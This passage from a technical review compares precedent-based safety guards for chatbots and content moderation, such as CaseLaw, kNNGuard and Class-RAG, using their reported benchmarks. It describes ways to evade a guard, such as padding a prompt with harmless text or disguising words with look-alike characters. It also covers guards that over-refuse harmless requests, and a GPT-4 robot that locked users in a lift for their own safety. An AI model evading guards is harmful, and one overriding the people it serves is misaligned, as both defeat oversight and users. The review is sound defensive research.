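| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% | Policy text; unclear whether labels were revised |
| Fine-tuned language model | 76.6% | 65.6% | Policy text; unclear whether labels were revised |
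| Language model with a fixed store of examples | 64.9% | 53.8% | Old labels |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 50.1% | No examples |
| Language model with policy text only | 49.8% | 46.1% | Policy text |

CaseLaw lost about one point, while Class-RAG, a fine-tuned language model that also reads retrieved examples, lost more than 12. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to CaseLaw's separation of meaning from policy. But they say only that CaseLaw received revised labels and the fixed store did not, without saying whether they updated Class-RAG's examples or retrained its model.

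If a fifth of the labels change, a guard that repeats all its old decisions loses about a fifth of its correct answers, but gains a few where an old mistake happens to match a new label. The system with the fixed store lost 17% of its recall in this way. Class-RAG lost 16% and the fine-tuned model 14%, so both behaved much like systems that had not received the new labels. If neither received them, the experiment shows that relabelling a store works, but not that it works better than retraining a model on the same labels.

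Under the original policy, which gives a fairer comparison, CaseLaw led Class-RAG by about five points in both precision and recall. It had a similar lead on CoPro, a public set of unsafe prompts and their safe rewrites, where its precision and recall both averaged about 90%. On comments from three Reddit communities, its precision was 87% to 90% and its recall was 90% to 92%, so the method is evidently not limited to one platform or one kind of hostility.

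On a live platform, most of CaseLaw's errors could still be on harmless posts. Its recall on safe posts was 88.3% under the original policy, so it gave the other 11.7% a risk level or sent them to a person. At that rate, if 10 out of 1,000 posts deserved a flag, it would flag or refer about 116 of the 990 harmless ones.

It's unclear how many of these would need a reviewer. Lu and colleagues define coverage as the share of posts that the system decides without a person, but they report no value for it. Because they count every referral as a miss, at most 11.7% of the safe posts can be referrals.

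### Where the accuracy comes from

To measure what the rewriting step contributes, the researchers embedded 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts in three ways, using the same embedding model each time.

| Text given to the embedding model | Precision on unsafe posts | Recall on unsafe posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original content, joined together | 67.4% | 64.6% |
| Summary by a language model | 74.0% | 72.5% |
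| NoteCap's form | 87.7% | 85.2% |

Replacing the original content with NoteCap's form added about 20 points, four times CaseLaw's lead over Class-RAG. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from a trained model that decides which parts of a post matter before the system retrieves any precedents. The gain was about as large on CoPro, so NoteCap also helps with material unlike the posts it was trained on. An auditor should read the completed form as well as the retrieved cases, because a missing phrase can lead the search to the wrong precedents.

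The number of votes matters less. Raising k from 4 to 16 increased precision on safe posts from 77% to 85% and recall from 76% to 88%. Raising it to 24 changed no result by more than two points. A few more precedents help outvote a badly labelled one, but beyond some point the added precedents are too different from the new case to add much.

The rewriting step also affects whether the guard cites the same cases each time. The researchers had four models fill in the form five times for each of the 5,000 validation posts, then checked whether the five most similar records changed between runs. With GPT-6.1-sol, the most consistent of the three general-purpose models, the records changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. With Qwen-3.8-Max, the figures were 22.6% and 17.5%. With NoteCap, the records never changed.

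NoteCap retrieves the same precedents when neither the post nor the store has changed, which is a considerable advantage for auditing. Otherwise, an operator who reran a post on appeal could get different precedents, and so have two different explanations even if the decision stayed the same. The experiment did not test whether the same cases come up when somebody rewords the post, which matters more against people trying to get around the guard.

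NoteCap also led to the most accurate decisions in this test, with 96.3% precision and 94.9% recall on unsafe posts. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers set the thresholds using the same validation posts.

### Choosing cases for the store

CaseLaw needs a large store. Its average F1 was 0.640 with 1,000 records, 0.723 with 5,000, 0.784 with 20,000 and 0.838 with 40,000. The last doubling still added more than 0.05, so F1 had not leveled off by 40,000 records.

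The mix of labels matters too. Lu and colleagues kept the store at 40,000 records and made one label increasingly common. When the most common label had eight times as many records as the rarest, F1 fell from 0.838 to 0.693, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A common label can win a vote because the store has more records of it near the new case. The researchers therefore advise operators to keep the labels balanced.

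Harmless posts far outnumber violations on most platforms, so a balanced store has to leave out many harmless posts. The vote then reflects how common each label is among nearby records, which can differ greatly from its frequency among real posts. This may help the guard catch rare violations, but it can also cause the guard to flag too much harmless content. An operator should test a balanced store on a sample with the real mix of posts.

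Near-duplicates were about as damaging as imbalance. When 75% of the 40,000 records had at least one near-duplicate, F1 fell to 0.695. Lost variety doesn't fully explain the damage, since a store with 25,616 distinct groups of cases scored 0.763, below the 0.784 of a store with only 20,000 records and no duplicates. This is probably because copies vote together. If a moderator mislabels a post and the store contains ten versions of it with the same label, one mistake can supply most of the 16 votes.

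The advice to avoid near-duplicates partly conflicts with the method of Feng and colleagues, who generated cases that differ in one detail. The duplicate experiment did not separate such useful pairs from plain repetition, so an operator should check the labels before deleting similar records.

New records come from the system's own logs. CaseLaw keeps recent decisions in a separate collection, where they are not yet counted in votes, and moderators check a sample from each batch. A batch can enter the store if the moderators agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. This prevents the guard from immediately using its own mistakes as precedents, but some can still enter the store later. If 5% of the labels in a 40,000-record store were wrong, it would contain 2,000 bad precedents, and those copied from the guard's errors might cluster around the same kinds of post.

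### From retraining to relabelling

After a policy change, moderators have to find the records it affects. In CaseLaw, they search by a few example posts and by keyword, then inspect the results and correct the labels and rationales. The embeddings stay the same because the content hasn't changed. The system keeps earlier versions of the labels, so an auditor can see which policy applied to an old decision.

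Relabelling a fifth of a 40,000-record store still takes about 67 hours at half a minute per record, not counting time spent on records that moderators inspect but leave unchanged. The thresholds may also need new values, and moderators would first have to relabel some of the validation posts used to set them. The experiment did not measure how many affected records a search would miss, and each missed record would keep voting for the old policy.

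Retraining a classifier would also require new labels, so the main advantage of a precedent store is that it avoids training, testing and releasing a new model. This advantage is large when a revision affects 50 records, which moderators could correct in under half an hour, but smaller when it affects most of the store.

TikTok has used a simpler system in production. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang et al., 2025) describes how the company responds to new trends in harmful videos. Moderators or a clustering program select "seed" videos from a trend, and the system compares each new video with them. If a video is similar enough to any seed, the system restricts it or sends it for review, depending on which similarity threshold it reaches. With this system, the team could handle a new trend within one day, compared with an average of five days for updating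 a classifier, and cut the operating cost of handling trends by over 80%.

On three live trends totaling 486 videos, the system found at least 95% of the videos in each, while TikTok's existing classifier found less than 3%. The seeds gave the system examples of trends that the classifier had never seen, so this test has the same limitation as the one for CaseLaw. It confirms that adding examples is faster than retraining, but not that it is more accurate than a retrained classifier.

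The saving also depends on earlier training. TikTok's embedding model learned from 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, and took 20 days to train on 32 graphics processors. Unlike CaseLaw, the system compares videos only with harmful examples, so a harmless video that resembles a seed can be flagged even if it more closely resembles one that moderators allowed. To address this, the team monitors the results and changes the seeds and thresholds when precision drops.

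### Voting with a language model's hidden states

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) reduced the store to 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts. It used the hidden states of an existing language model instead of training a model to pick out the relevant evidence. A language model passes text through a series of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token. The last token's hidden state can reflect everything before it, so it can serve as an embedding of the whole prompt.

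Hidden states may have an advantage over ordinary embeddings, because the operator can put an instruction describing what to distinguish before each prompt. The model then processes the prompt in light of that instruction. *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary by Mindgard, the security company that carried out the research with Lancaster University, gives the example of a harmless programming question and a malicious request to run code. The two may share much of their wording, so an ordinary embedding may place them close together.

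Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation. At each of nine layers, the guard finds the 13 stored examples nearest to the new prompt. The distance d to an example is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and the example's weight w is 1 ÷ d, so closer examples count for more. With y = 1 for a forbidden example and y = 0 for an allowed one, the risk score of the layer is:

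risk = (sum of w × y) ÷ (sum of w)

The five records in the CaseLaw example have distances of 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.21, which give weights of about 11.1, 8.3, 6.3, 5.6 and 4.8. All five count because there are no individual thresholds. The two refusals have a combined weight of 13.9 out of 36.0, so the risk score is about 0.39. Without weights, the score would be 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40, so the weights make little difference when the distances are similar.

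The weights matter much more if one record is almost identical to the request. If the operator adds a refusal with a similarity of 0.99, its weight is 100 and the risk score jumps to 0.84. In CaseLaw, the same record would have only one vote. It would make the vote two to two, and the guard would refuse the request because the refusals would have the higher mean similarity. If there had been three votes for allowing the request, the new record would have changed nothing. Distance weighting lets an operator correct a specific error with one example, but it gives a false example the same power.

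kNNGuard then combines the nine scores. Layers in which the allowed and forbidden examples lie further apart, relative to the spread within each group, get more weight. A second branch of the guard calculates a risk score in the same way from an ordinary embedding. Each branch's confidence is the distance of its score from 0.5. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the guard uses the more confident branch, and otherwise it takes an average weighted by confidence.

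For example, suppose the hidden-state branch gives a score of 0.39, so its confidence is 0.11. If the embedding branch gives 0.80, its confidence is 0.30, and the guard uses only that score. If the embedding branch gives 0.65 instead, the two confidences are close, so the guard combines the scores and gets about 0.54. The operator's threshold then determines whether the guard blocks the prompt.

Mindgard reports an average F1 of 0.874 for the guard across six kinds of material, the highest of the guards it tested. Its false positive and false negative rates added up to 26.3% on average. The guard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 for a fine-tuned guard that keeps chatbots on topic and 455 for a fine-tuned safety guard.

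kNNGuard's scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.991 and 0.993 on two tests about programming and 0.953 on medical prompts, where it mainly had to recognise whether a prompt was on topic. If the overall average gives the six tests equal weight, kNNGuard averaged only about 0.77 on the other three, which covered general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material an AI system processes). The fine-tuned safety guard scored 0.792 on the safety-related tests that Mindgard considered relevant to it. For safety decisions, kNNGuard's clear advantages are therefore its speed and ease of change rather than its accuracy.

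Processing the 100 examples took 7.95 seconds. With a full set of 13,854 prompts, preparation took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same language model took almost seven hours. These times do not include choosing and labelling the examples, but 100 is few enough for a committee to discuss each one.

Individual decisions are hard to explain even when the store is small. An inspector could read all 100 examples in an afternoon, but would not see why a language model places one prompt near another. Each of the nine layers can have different neighbours, and the embedding branch adds another 13, so up to 130 weighted votes go into a decision. An operator could list the examples with the most total weight, but would have to do this separately for each decision.

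The store also works with only one language model, because each model has its own hidden states. Moving to another model means processing the examples again, which is quick, and checking the decision threshold. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tested this with a similar guard built at the software company Intuit. It stores about 65,000 examples and averages the share of malicious neighbours over a range of layers. When they moved it to a new model with the old settings, its F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Changing only the threshold raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.98.

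### Long inputs

Most tests of kNNGuard used short prompts, but people also give chatbots long documents. Ronchetti tested the guard with two language models on Aegis 2.0, a set of harmful and harmless content. On inputs of up to 256 tokens, the hidden-state branch had an average AUROC of 0.742. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, this fell to 0.554, only slightly better than guessing. The combined guard fell less, from 0.778 to 0.721, because the performance of its embedding branch declined less.

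Ronchetti identifies three causes. First, hidden states change with the length of the input, whatever its content. All the stored examples were short, so a long harmless prompt could end up far from the short harmless ones. Second, the embedding model cuts off everything after 256 tokens. Third, a single list of numbers has to represent thousands of tokens, so a short harmful passage may leave little trace in it.

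He then tried several repairs that required no training. The table gives the AUROC on long inputs from Aegis 2.0. The repairs in the last two rows build on the separate stores.

| Version of the guard | Hidden states only | Both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Original store of short examples | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| One store with short and long examples | 0.672 | 0.876 |
| Separate stores for short and long inputs | 0.722 | 0.886 |
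| Embedding model that accepts long texts | 0.722 | 0.828 |
| Scoring in sections of 256 tokens as well | 0.828 | 0.853 |

Including long examples helped most. A single mixed store was almost as good as separate ones on long inputs, but it made the guard slightly worse on short inputs. With separate stores, the guard uses the input's length to select a store, and its results on short prompts stay the same. But the operator needs to collect and label another 100 examples and apply any policy change to both stores.

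For the last repair, the guard calculated a risk score at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores, so a harmful section could stand out even if the rest of the document was harmless. This greatly improved the hidden-state branch. But the best combined result came from the separate stores with the original embedding model, which read only the first 256 tokens.

In the long harmful prompts from Aegis 2.0, the harmful topic appeared at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, so the first 256 tokens were usually enough. An attacker who knows about the limit could start with a page of harmless text. The version that did best on this test may therefore be the wrong choice against deliberate evasion.

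In a second test, the guard had to judge whether an earlier passage supported an answer. The embedding branch performed close to chance at every length, even when nothing was cut off, because resemblance to stored examples does not show whether an answer contradicts a particular passage. The hidden-state branch's AUROC fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones, and the best repair raised it only to 0.607. Length may not explain the whole drop, since the short examples all came from one source dataset and the long inputs may have come largely from others.

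Long inputs are a problem for other guards too. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard configurations, most of them based on fine-tuned language models. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, recall on harmful texts fell by 50 percentage points on average. When the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead, recall fell by only 18 points, which suggests that dilution was the main cause of the drop.

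CaseLaw's evidence field might reduce dilution, because it picks out suspicious fragments before the embedding model runs. But NoteCap would first have to find the right fragment in a long document, and Lu and colleagues did not test this separately.

CaseLaw can also leave a decision to a person, a safeguard that kNNGuard lacks. kNNGuard's formula always produces a score, which doesn't show how far away the neighbours are. If all five records in the earlier example were four times as far from the request, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the risk score would still be 0.39. None of those records would then reach CaseLaw's threshold, so it would send the request to a reviewer.

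In Ronchetti's test with passages and answers, the average distance to the 13 nearest examples rose from about 0.69 on short inputs to 0.86 on longer ones. A limit on distance could have flagged many of these longer inputs as unlike anything in the store. The operator would have to set the limit carefully, because a strict one would also send reviewers many long but harmless documents.

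## Language models that read retrieved cases before deciding

A voting guard uses only a precedent's label and its similarity to the new request. In the second design, a retrieval-augmented classifier, the guard puts the retrieved cases into a language model's prompt and the model decides. The model can compare the wording of the cases, consider their recorded reasons and reject a precedent that looks similar but concerns something else.

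### One request through Class-RAG

In October 2024, Meta published *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues), an early guard of this kind. Its library comes from the 61,128 training prompts in the CoPro dataset. For each concept, a clustering program sorted the safe prompts into seven groups and picked the most central prompt from each, then did the same with the unsafe prompts. This produced 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe records, each with a prompt, a label, an embedding and a short explanation.

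One training example is a sentence about a surgeon whose steady hand guides a scalpel through delicate tissue. The guard embeds the sentence and retrieves the two nearest safe records and the two nearest unsafe ones. The nearest unsafe record is almost the same sentence, with the explanation that a description of surgery may trigger self-harm. The nearest safe record describes a surgeon's "confident" hand, with the explanation that the text is neutral and professional. A vote over the four records would always be tied, so the model has to compare their content.

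The guard uses Llama-3-8B, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts with four retrieved records each. They trained it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" first, then cite one or more of the records and give its reasoning. In the surgeon example, the correct answer was "unsafe", citing the nearly identical unsafe record. In use, the guard stops after the first word to save time and takes the model's probability for "unsafe" as the risk score. An operator can therefore see which four records the model was given, but gets no citation or reasoning.

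The surgeon example also shows a weakness in the library. The explanations give no good reason to treat a steady hand differently from a confident one. A larger language model wrote each explanation after receiving the label, so it had to justify the label whether or not it was correct. In another example prompt, the explanation of an unsafe record is just an error message. Such problems are easy to spot, but only if someone reads the records.

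### What changing the library does

Chen and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A guard that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one scores 1. Class-RAG scored 1.000 on unaltered CoPro prompts, as did the same language model fine-tuned without retrieval, so the test was too easy to show any benefit from retrieval.

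The researchers then disguised the prompts in eight ways, for example with typos, extra spaces or look-alike characters. Class-RAG averaged 0.938 across the original and disguised prompts, and the model without retrieval averaged 0.908. Retrieval helped most with look-alike characters, raising the score from 0.697 to 0.805. On a second set of prompts, chosen to differ from the training data, the averages were 0.920 and 0.915, and Class-RAG did worse when words were merged or split. Retrieval therefore gave only modest protection against disguised text, and these disguises are simple compared with a deliberate jailbreak.

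New examples had a much larger effect on unfamiliar material. On I2P++, which combines unsafe image prompts with ordinary photo captions, Class-RAG scored 0.229 with its original library, while a smaller classifier that Meta had already trained on moderation data scored 0.361. Adding 1,691 examples raised Class-RAG's score to 0.791 without retraining. The first 212 examples produced most of the gain. They raised the average score, which also covers disguised prompts, from 0.235 to 0.501, and the full set raised it to 0.677. Some of the added examples came from I2P++ itself, so the result applies to an operator who already has samples of the new material.

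Irrelevant precedents can be worse than none. On the same mixture of original and disguised prompts, the model averaged 0.303 with no examples and 0.235 with four from the original library. Class-RAG always retrieves four records, however little they resemble the prompt. Requiring a minimum similarity, as CaseLaw does with its thresholds, might have prevented some of this drop.

Chen and colleagues reversed every label and removed the explanations to test whether the model follows its library. The model changed its answer from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama's safety training. An operator can thus easily make this guard stricter by adding cases, but may struggle to make it more lenient. This resistance is reassuring when the content is plainly harmful, as much of it was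 in this test, but it is a problem for somebody who successfully appeals a wrong refusal, because the corrected precedent may not change the next decision. Borderline requests such as the cleaning question might be easier to shift, especially with an explanation in the record, but the experiment did not examine them separately.

### Class-RAG in later comparisons

Later researchers have mostly used Class-RAG as a baseline. Lu and colleagues found it the strongest alternative to CaseLaw on CoPro and on their own posts. But on comments from three Reddit communities, Llama Guard matched or beat Class-RAG on most measures without reading any cases. In one community, Llama Guard's precision was 85.5%, compared with 78.2% for Class-RAG.

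In *CARO*, Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) tested Class-RAG on Chinese posts, many of them ambiguous. Its average F1 was 75.5%, compared with 64.3% for the small language model Qwen2.5-7B without examples. But ordinary fine-tuning raised that model's score to 84.2%, and the much larger DeepSeek V3 scored 80.3% without examples or fine-tuning. Both studies came from developers of competing systems, who may not have tuned Class-RAG as carefully as their own. Even so, the results give little reason to choose this design for accuracy alone when an operator has enough labelled data for fine-tuning.

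Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. A fixed store may contain no good match for a new post, and a model that receives a good match may be unable to apply it. They therefore trained a model on written analogies between posts and retrieved cases. The trained model makes up comparison cases to suit each new post instead of searching a store. Its F1 was 89.2%, the best in the test. But because nobody decided those cases, an auditor can't look them up and an operator can't correct them.

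### Precedents for judging images

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) applied the design to images in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*. Their work at Amazon addresses customers who want their own policies but have only a few labelled images for each. In their system, each precedent combines an image, policy and label supplied by people with a caption and rationale written by a model that can read images.

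In one example, the image shows a hand holding a pill bottle with the word "Drugs" on it, and the policy forbids content about illegal activity. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model describes the image in a caption.
2. It predicts whether the image violates the policy.
3. It writes a rationale for its own prediction.
4. If the prediction matches the human label, the system stores the result as a precedent.
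5. If not, the system tells the model that its analysis was wrong and asks what the caption missed or misread. The model revises the caption, then predicts and explains again.
6. If the new prediction is right, the system stores the revised version. Otherwise, the image doesn't become a precedent.

The model explains its own prediction because Yang and colleagues found that it invented more reasons when asked to justify a given label. The revision step partly undoes this safeguard, because in a yes-or-no task a model told that its first answer was wrong can infer the right one and may then write a rationale to fit it.

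No human reviews the rationales. For the pill bottle, the model's rationale was that pills and the word "Drugs" suggest drug use, which is illegal. A reviewer might object that the bottle could contain medicine. The stored label would still come from a human, but later decisions would rely on a rationale that no human had approved.

The critique step raised the share of labelled images that became precedents from 74.7% to 90.2%. With the larger store, F1 rose from 0.726 to 0.794. For the remaining tenth of images, the model's answer differed from the human label twice. Some of these labels may be errors, but others probably reflect decisions distinctive to the customer's policy. The store omits those decisions even though it is meant to teach the model that policy.

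To judge a new image, the guard captions it and retrieves the precedent with the most similar image. It then prompts the model for a yes-or-no answer, supplying the precedent's policy, the policy's definition and the precedent's rationale. The prompt omits the precedent's label, though the rationale will often reveal it.

### What the image precedents contributed

Yang and colleagues tested the guard on UnsafeBench, a set of real and generated images covering 11 policies, from hate and violence to spam. They used 16 training images per policy. The guard had to identify which policy an image might violate. With retrieved precedents, overall F1 rose from 0.584 to 0.726 for GPT-4o, from 0.569 to 0.691 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 0.552 to 0.613 for LLaVA, a smaller open model.

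The comparison favoured the precedents, because the models without them saw only the definitions of the 11 policies and no labelled cases. The gain therefore reflects both the labelled data and its presentation as precedents. When the researchers added randomly chosen labelled examples to the definitions for LLaVA, F1 fell to 0.336, so the improvement also depends heavily on how relevant the examples are.

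Much of the benefit seems to come from finding the right policy. The researchers repeated the test with one policy at a time, so that the model knew which one to apply:

| Model | Policies in the test | F1 with definitions only | F1 with precedents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.584 | 0.726 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 1 at a time | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.059 |
| LLaVA | 11 | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.061 |
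| LLaVA | 1 at a time | 0.639 | 0.654 | 0.015 |

More than half of each gain disappeared. The results for individual policies fit this pattern. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.273 to 0.743 on images about health and from 0.290 to 0.659 on spam, but fell slightly on sexual images. Most models already recognise nudity, but a picture of a vaccination is harmless by ordinary standards, so a model may not connect it to the health policy without a precedent.

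An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time, gave a similar result. When LLaVA retrieved precedents by their captions, F1 was 0.722 with both the policy and the rationale in the prompt, 0.706 with only the policy and 0.702 with only the rationale. Either part alone was almost as useful as both. (These scores are higher than those in the main test, and the study doesn't state how many images the ablation used.) If the policy alone is nearly enough, an operator could also retrieve passages of the policy directly. Willats, Pennington and colleagues did this for hate speech in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) and reached accuracy comparable to that of leading commercial systems.

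The choice of precedent mattered more than its contents. Always using the nearest caption gave an F1 of 0.664, while ignoring matches with a similarity below 0.8 gave 0.722. Comparing images instead of captions raised the F1 to 0.766, probably because captions leave out details.

The researchers also fine-tuned LLaVA on the captions and labels from the precedents. With 16 images per policy, the fine-tuned model scored 0.653 on its own and 0.688 when it also retrieved precedents. LlavaGuard, the same base model fine-tuned on written policies, scored 0.622.

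The difference was larger for new policies. In each of 11 trials, the models trained on ten policies with 160 images each, then adapted to the remaining one with 16 images. The precedent-based guard therefore had cases from the new policy in its store, although the policy was not part of the initial training. Its average F1 on the new policy was 0.659, compared with 0.492 for LlavaGuard. The advantage came from flagging more images. The guard caught 64.7% of the violations, compared with 35.9% for LlavaGuard, but its precision was lower, at 67.2% compared with 78.4%.

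### Harmful content that retrieval misses

Missed violations are a wider problem for this design. In *RAG-Safe*, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) built two ordinary retrieval pipelines, one with commercial models and one with open models. Both caught only about 44% of the content that should have been flagged.

RAG-Safe tries to increase this share in three ways. It adds paraphrases of training examples, especially ones near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. It retrieves a more varied set of cases, so that one kind of case doesn't dominate. It changes the decision rule to favour catching harm. Together, these measures raised recall to about 56% with both sets of models, while accuracy stayed at about 66%.

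The guard still missed 44 out of 100 harmful items. The precedents may also have contributed little to the improvement, since a classifier without retrieval behaved similarly when the researchers set it up to favour recall. The test set was small, but the researchers kept each paraphrase in the same set as its original, whether training or test, so the guard couldn't score well by recognising a reworded training example.

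Results on hateful and toxic text are mixed too. In *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025), retrieved examples helped a small model much more than random ones did, and the resulting system beat some fine-tuned models. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), similar examples improved toxicity detection for only one of four models, GPT-4o, and only when it was given at least three of them.

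### Reading compared with voting

*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with a distance-weighted vote on 19 tabular datasets, covering subjects such as credit, health and customer behaviour. To make the comparison fair, both methods used the same eight nearest examples for each new item. The vote was right 85.5% of the time, and the best language model 85.3%. The other three models were two to four percentage points behind the vote.

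The models were most useful when the neighbours disagreed. When the eight labels were split four to four, three of the models beat the vote, the best by 3.6 points. When five, six or seven neighbours agreed, the vote was better than every model. The models also lost their advantage on evenly split cases when the neighbours were far away.

Text is a better test than tables of numbers, which give a language model little to read. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used news reports and party manifestos that people had sorted into categories. On two of three tasks, retrieved examples greatly improved the results of the small model Mistral-7B, but a simple vote over the same examples achieved 74% to 93% of that improvement. The model again helped most when the leading labels had similar support, and when all the retrieved examples had the same label,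 the vote did at least as well as the model.

These experiments used fairly small open models and did not concern safety decisions, so a current frontier model might gain more from reading retrieved cases. They still suggest that a vote could settle requests whose close precedents all agree, while a language model would handle those whose close precedents conflict and a person would handle those without close precedents.

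Mishra and colleagues also found that retrieving the nearest examples overall usually worked better than retrieving some from each category, which casts doubt on Class-RAG's practice of always retrieving two safe and two unsafe cases. If nine of the ten nearest precedents are refusals, that proportion is informative, and retrieving two of each discards it. A balanced selection does guarantee a case on each side, which may help the model find the decisive difference.

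The main reason to let a model read the cases is that it can find that difference. In the cleaning example, a model that reads both precedents can notice that the neighbour case involved a wish to hurt somebody, set that case aside for that reason, and follow the bathroom case. A vote can reach the same result only with suitable thresholds or a closer case.

A model that is free to distinguish a precedent can also ignore it without good reason. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, when five to seven neighbours agreed, all four models replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer more often than they corrected a wrong vote. An operator who needs an appeal decision to bind the guard should therefore not rely on the model to follow it, and could instead apply binding precedents by a fixed rule before the model reads the others.

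Voting is also more repeatable. Once CaseLaw has retrieved its records, it calculates the result by simple arithmetic. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which covers criminal hate speech, points out that a reading model's answer can depend on which examples it sees, how many, and in what order. In *SMARTER* (2025), GPT-5-chat's scores for classifying implicit hate ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 over three random seeds, with 16 examples in the prompt. Retrieval replaces the random choice of examples with a fixed one, but only until the store changes. A new record can then push another out of the prompt or alter the order, with an effect on the answer that is hard to predict, whereas in a vote without distance weights it replaces at most one vote.

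Reading retrieved cases also takes more computation. Class-RAG outputs a single word, but the model must process four cases and their explanations for every request. Increasing the number of cases to eight raised its average score on I2P++ from 0.677 to 0.721 but made every prompt longer. Enlarging the library takes fewer resources because it adds only storage and search. Written reasoning adds further computation, and the model trained by Wu and colleagues produced about 333 extra tokens per post.

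In return, a reading guard is more flexible. It can combine a precedent with a written definition, apply a precedent's reasoning to other cases, and work with a commercial model whose weights the operator can't change. Its precedents are ordinary text and images, so a new model can read the same store, whereas kNNGuard has to process its examples again for each model. Relabelling precedents can also change a reading model's decisions substantially. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two common labels on the retrieved examples but kept the original definitions in the prompt, the F1 of a 70-billion-parameter model on reports of political violence fell from 0.806 to 0.430. This sensitivity would help an operator introduce a new policy, but it would also let a batch of wrongly labelled cases override a correct policy.

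## Whether past cases improve on written rules alone

A guard that can read precedents can also read a written policy, so collecting and maintaining cases is worthwhile only if they lead to better decisions than the policy alone.

### What rules leave open

The main argument for written rules is that they are general and public. A single sentence, such as "give no help with making dangerous substances", covers requests that nobody has made yet. An operator can publish it before the first request arrives, so users can plan around it and critics can object to it, whereas few people could review 40,000 past decisions to do either.

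The argument for using cases is that words such as "help" are vague. If a chatbot names the cleaning products that give off a toxic gas, it is unclear whether that counts as helping somebody make the gas. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rule-makers don't know what situations will arise and haven't fully settled what they would want in them. Caputo argues that legal systems deal with this by letting a democratic authority issue general rules, which gain specific content as officials apply them.

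*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a vague rule. GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby while a deadly virus was spreading outside, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety.

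He and colleagues tested two ways to improve the rules themselves. One revises an ambiguous rule until a panel of models disagrees less about what it requires. The other adds instructions on how to interpret the rule. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, both methods made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent. Consistent models may still misread a rule in the same way, but the result shows that outperforming a vague rule is weak evidence that past cases improve on written rules. *CHAIRO* (2026) found that explicit, precise rules made moderation more accurate, although its method derives those rules from retrieved cases.

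### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang replaced the rules with precedents. Their method, Case Law Grounding, has three steps:

1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new one.
2. The decision-maker marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the chosen precedents becomes the new decision. The closest case breaks a tie.

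People did the second step on a web page that showed the new comment beside the 15 cases. In the automated version, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, received the past cases one at a time, each with its decision, and answered "relevant" or "not relevant". The model only chose which cases counted in the vote and did not judge the new comment directly.

The method always produces an answer, because if the decision-maker rejects all 15 cases, the system adopts the decision on the closest one. A judge who found that no precedent applied could instead decide the case afresh or turn to a statute.

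For comparison, other participants received a list of written rules, ticked those that applied and made their own decision. GPT-4 Turbo received the same rules. Three of the five groups were Reddit communities, where the task was to keep or remove comments. The other two were people who rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both of these groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been targeted by them. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the moderators had done with the Reddit comment or the group's average rating of the post, rounded to a whole number.

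The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Toxicity raters, never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, but the human results come from few comments. Each of the experiment's 95 participants judged ten items, and everyone in the r/Coronavirus group judged the same ten comments.

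The cases also had the advantage of coming from the same data as the correct answers, so they recorded how each group had actually decided. The rules were less specific. Both groups of toxicity raters had the same list of rules, even though people who have been targets of abuse tend to give higher ratings. The experiment is good evidence that past decisions contain information missing from published rules, but it doesn't show how much cases add to rules, because no participant had both.

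Reading the cases was not enough to produce the gains. After choosing precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow those precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. Participants often picked out the relevant cases but then failed to draw the conclusion those cases supported.

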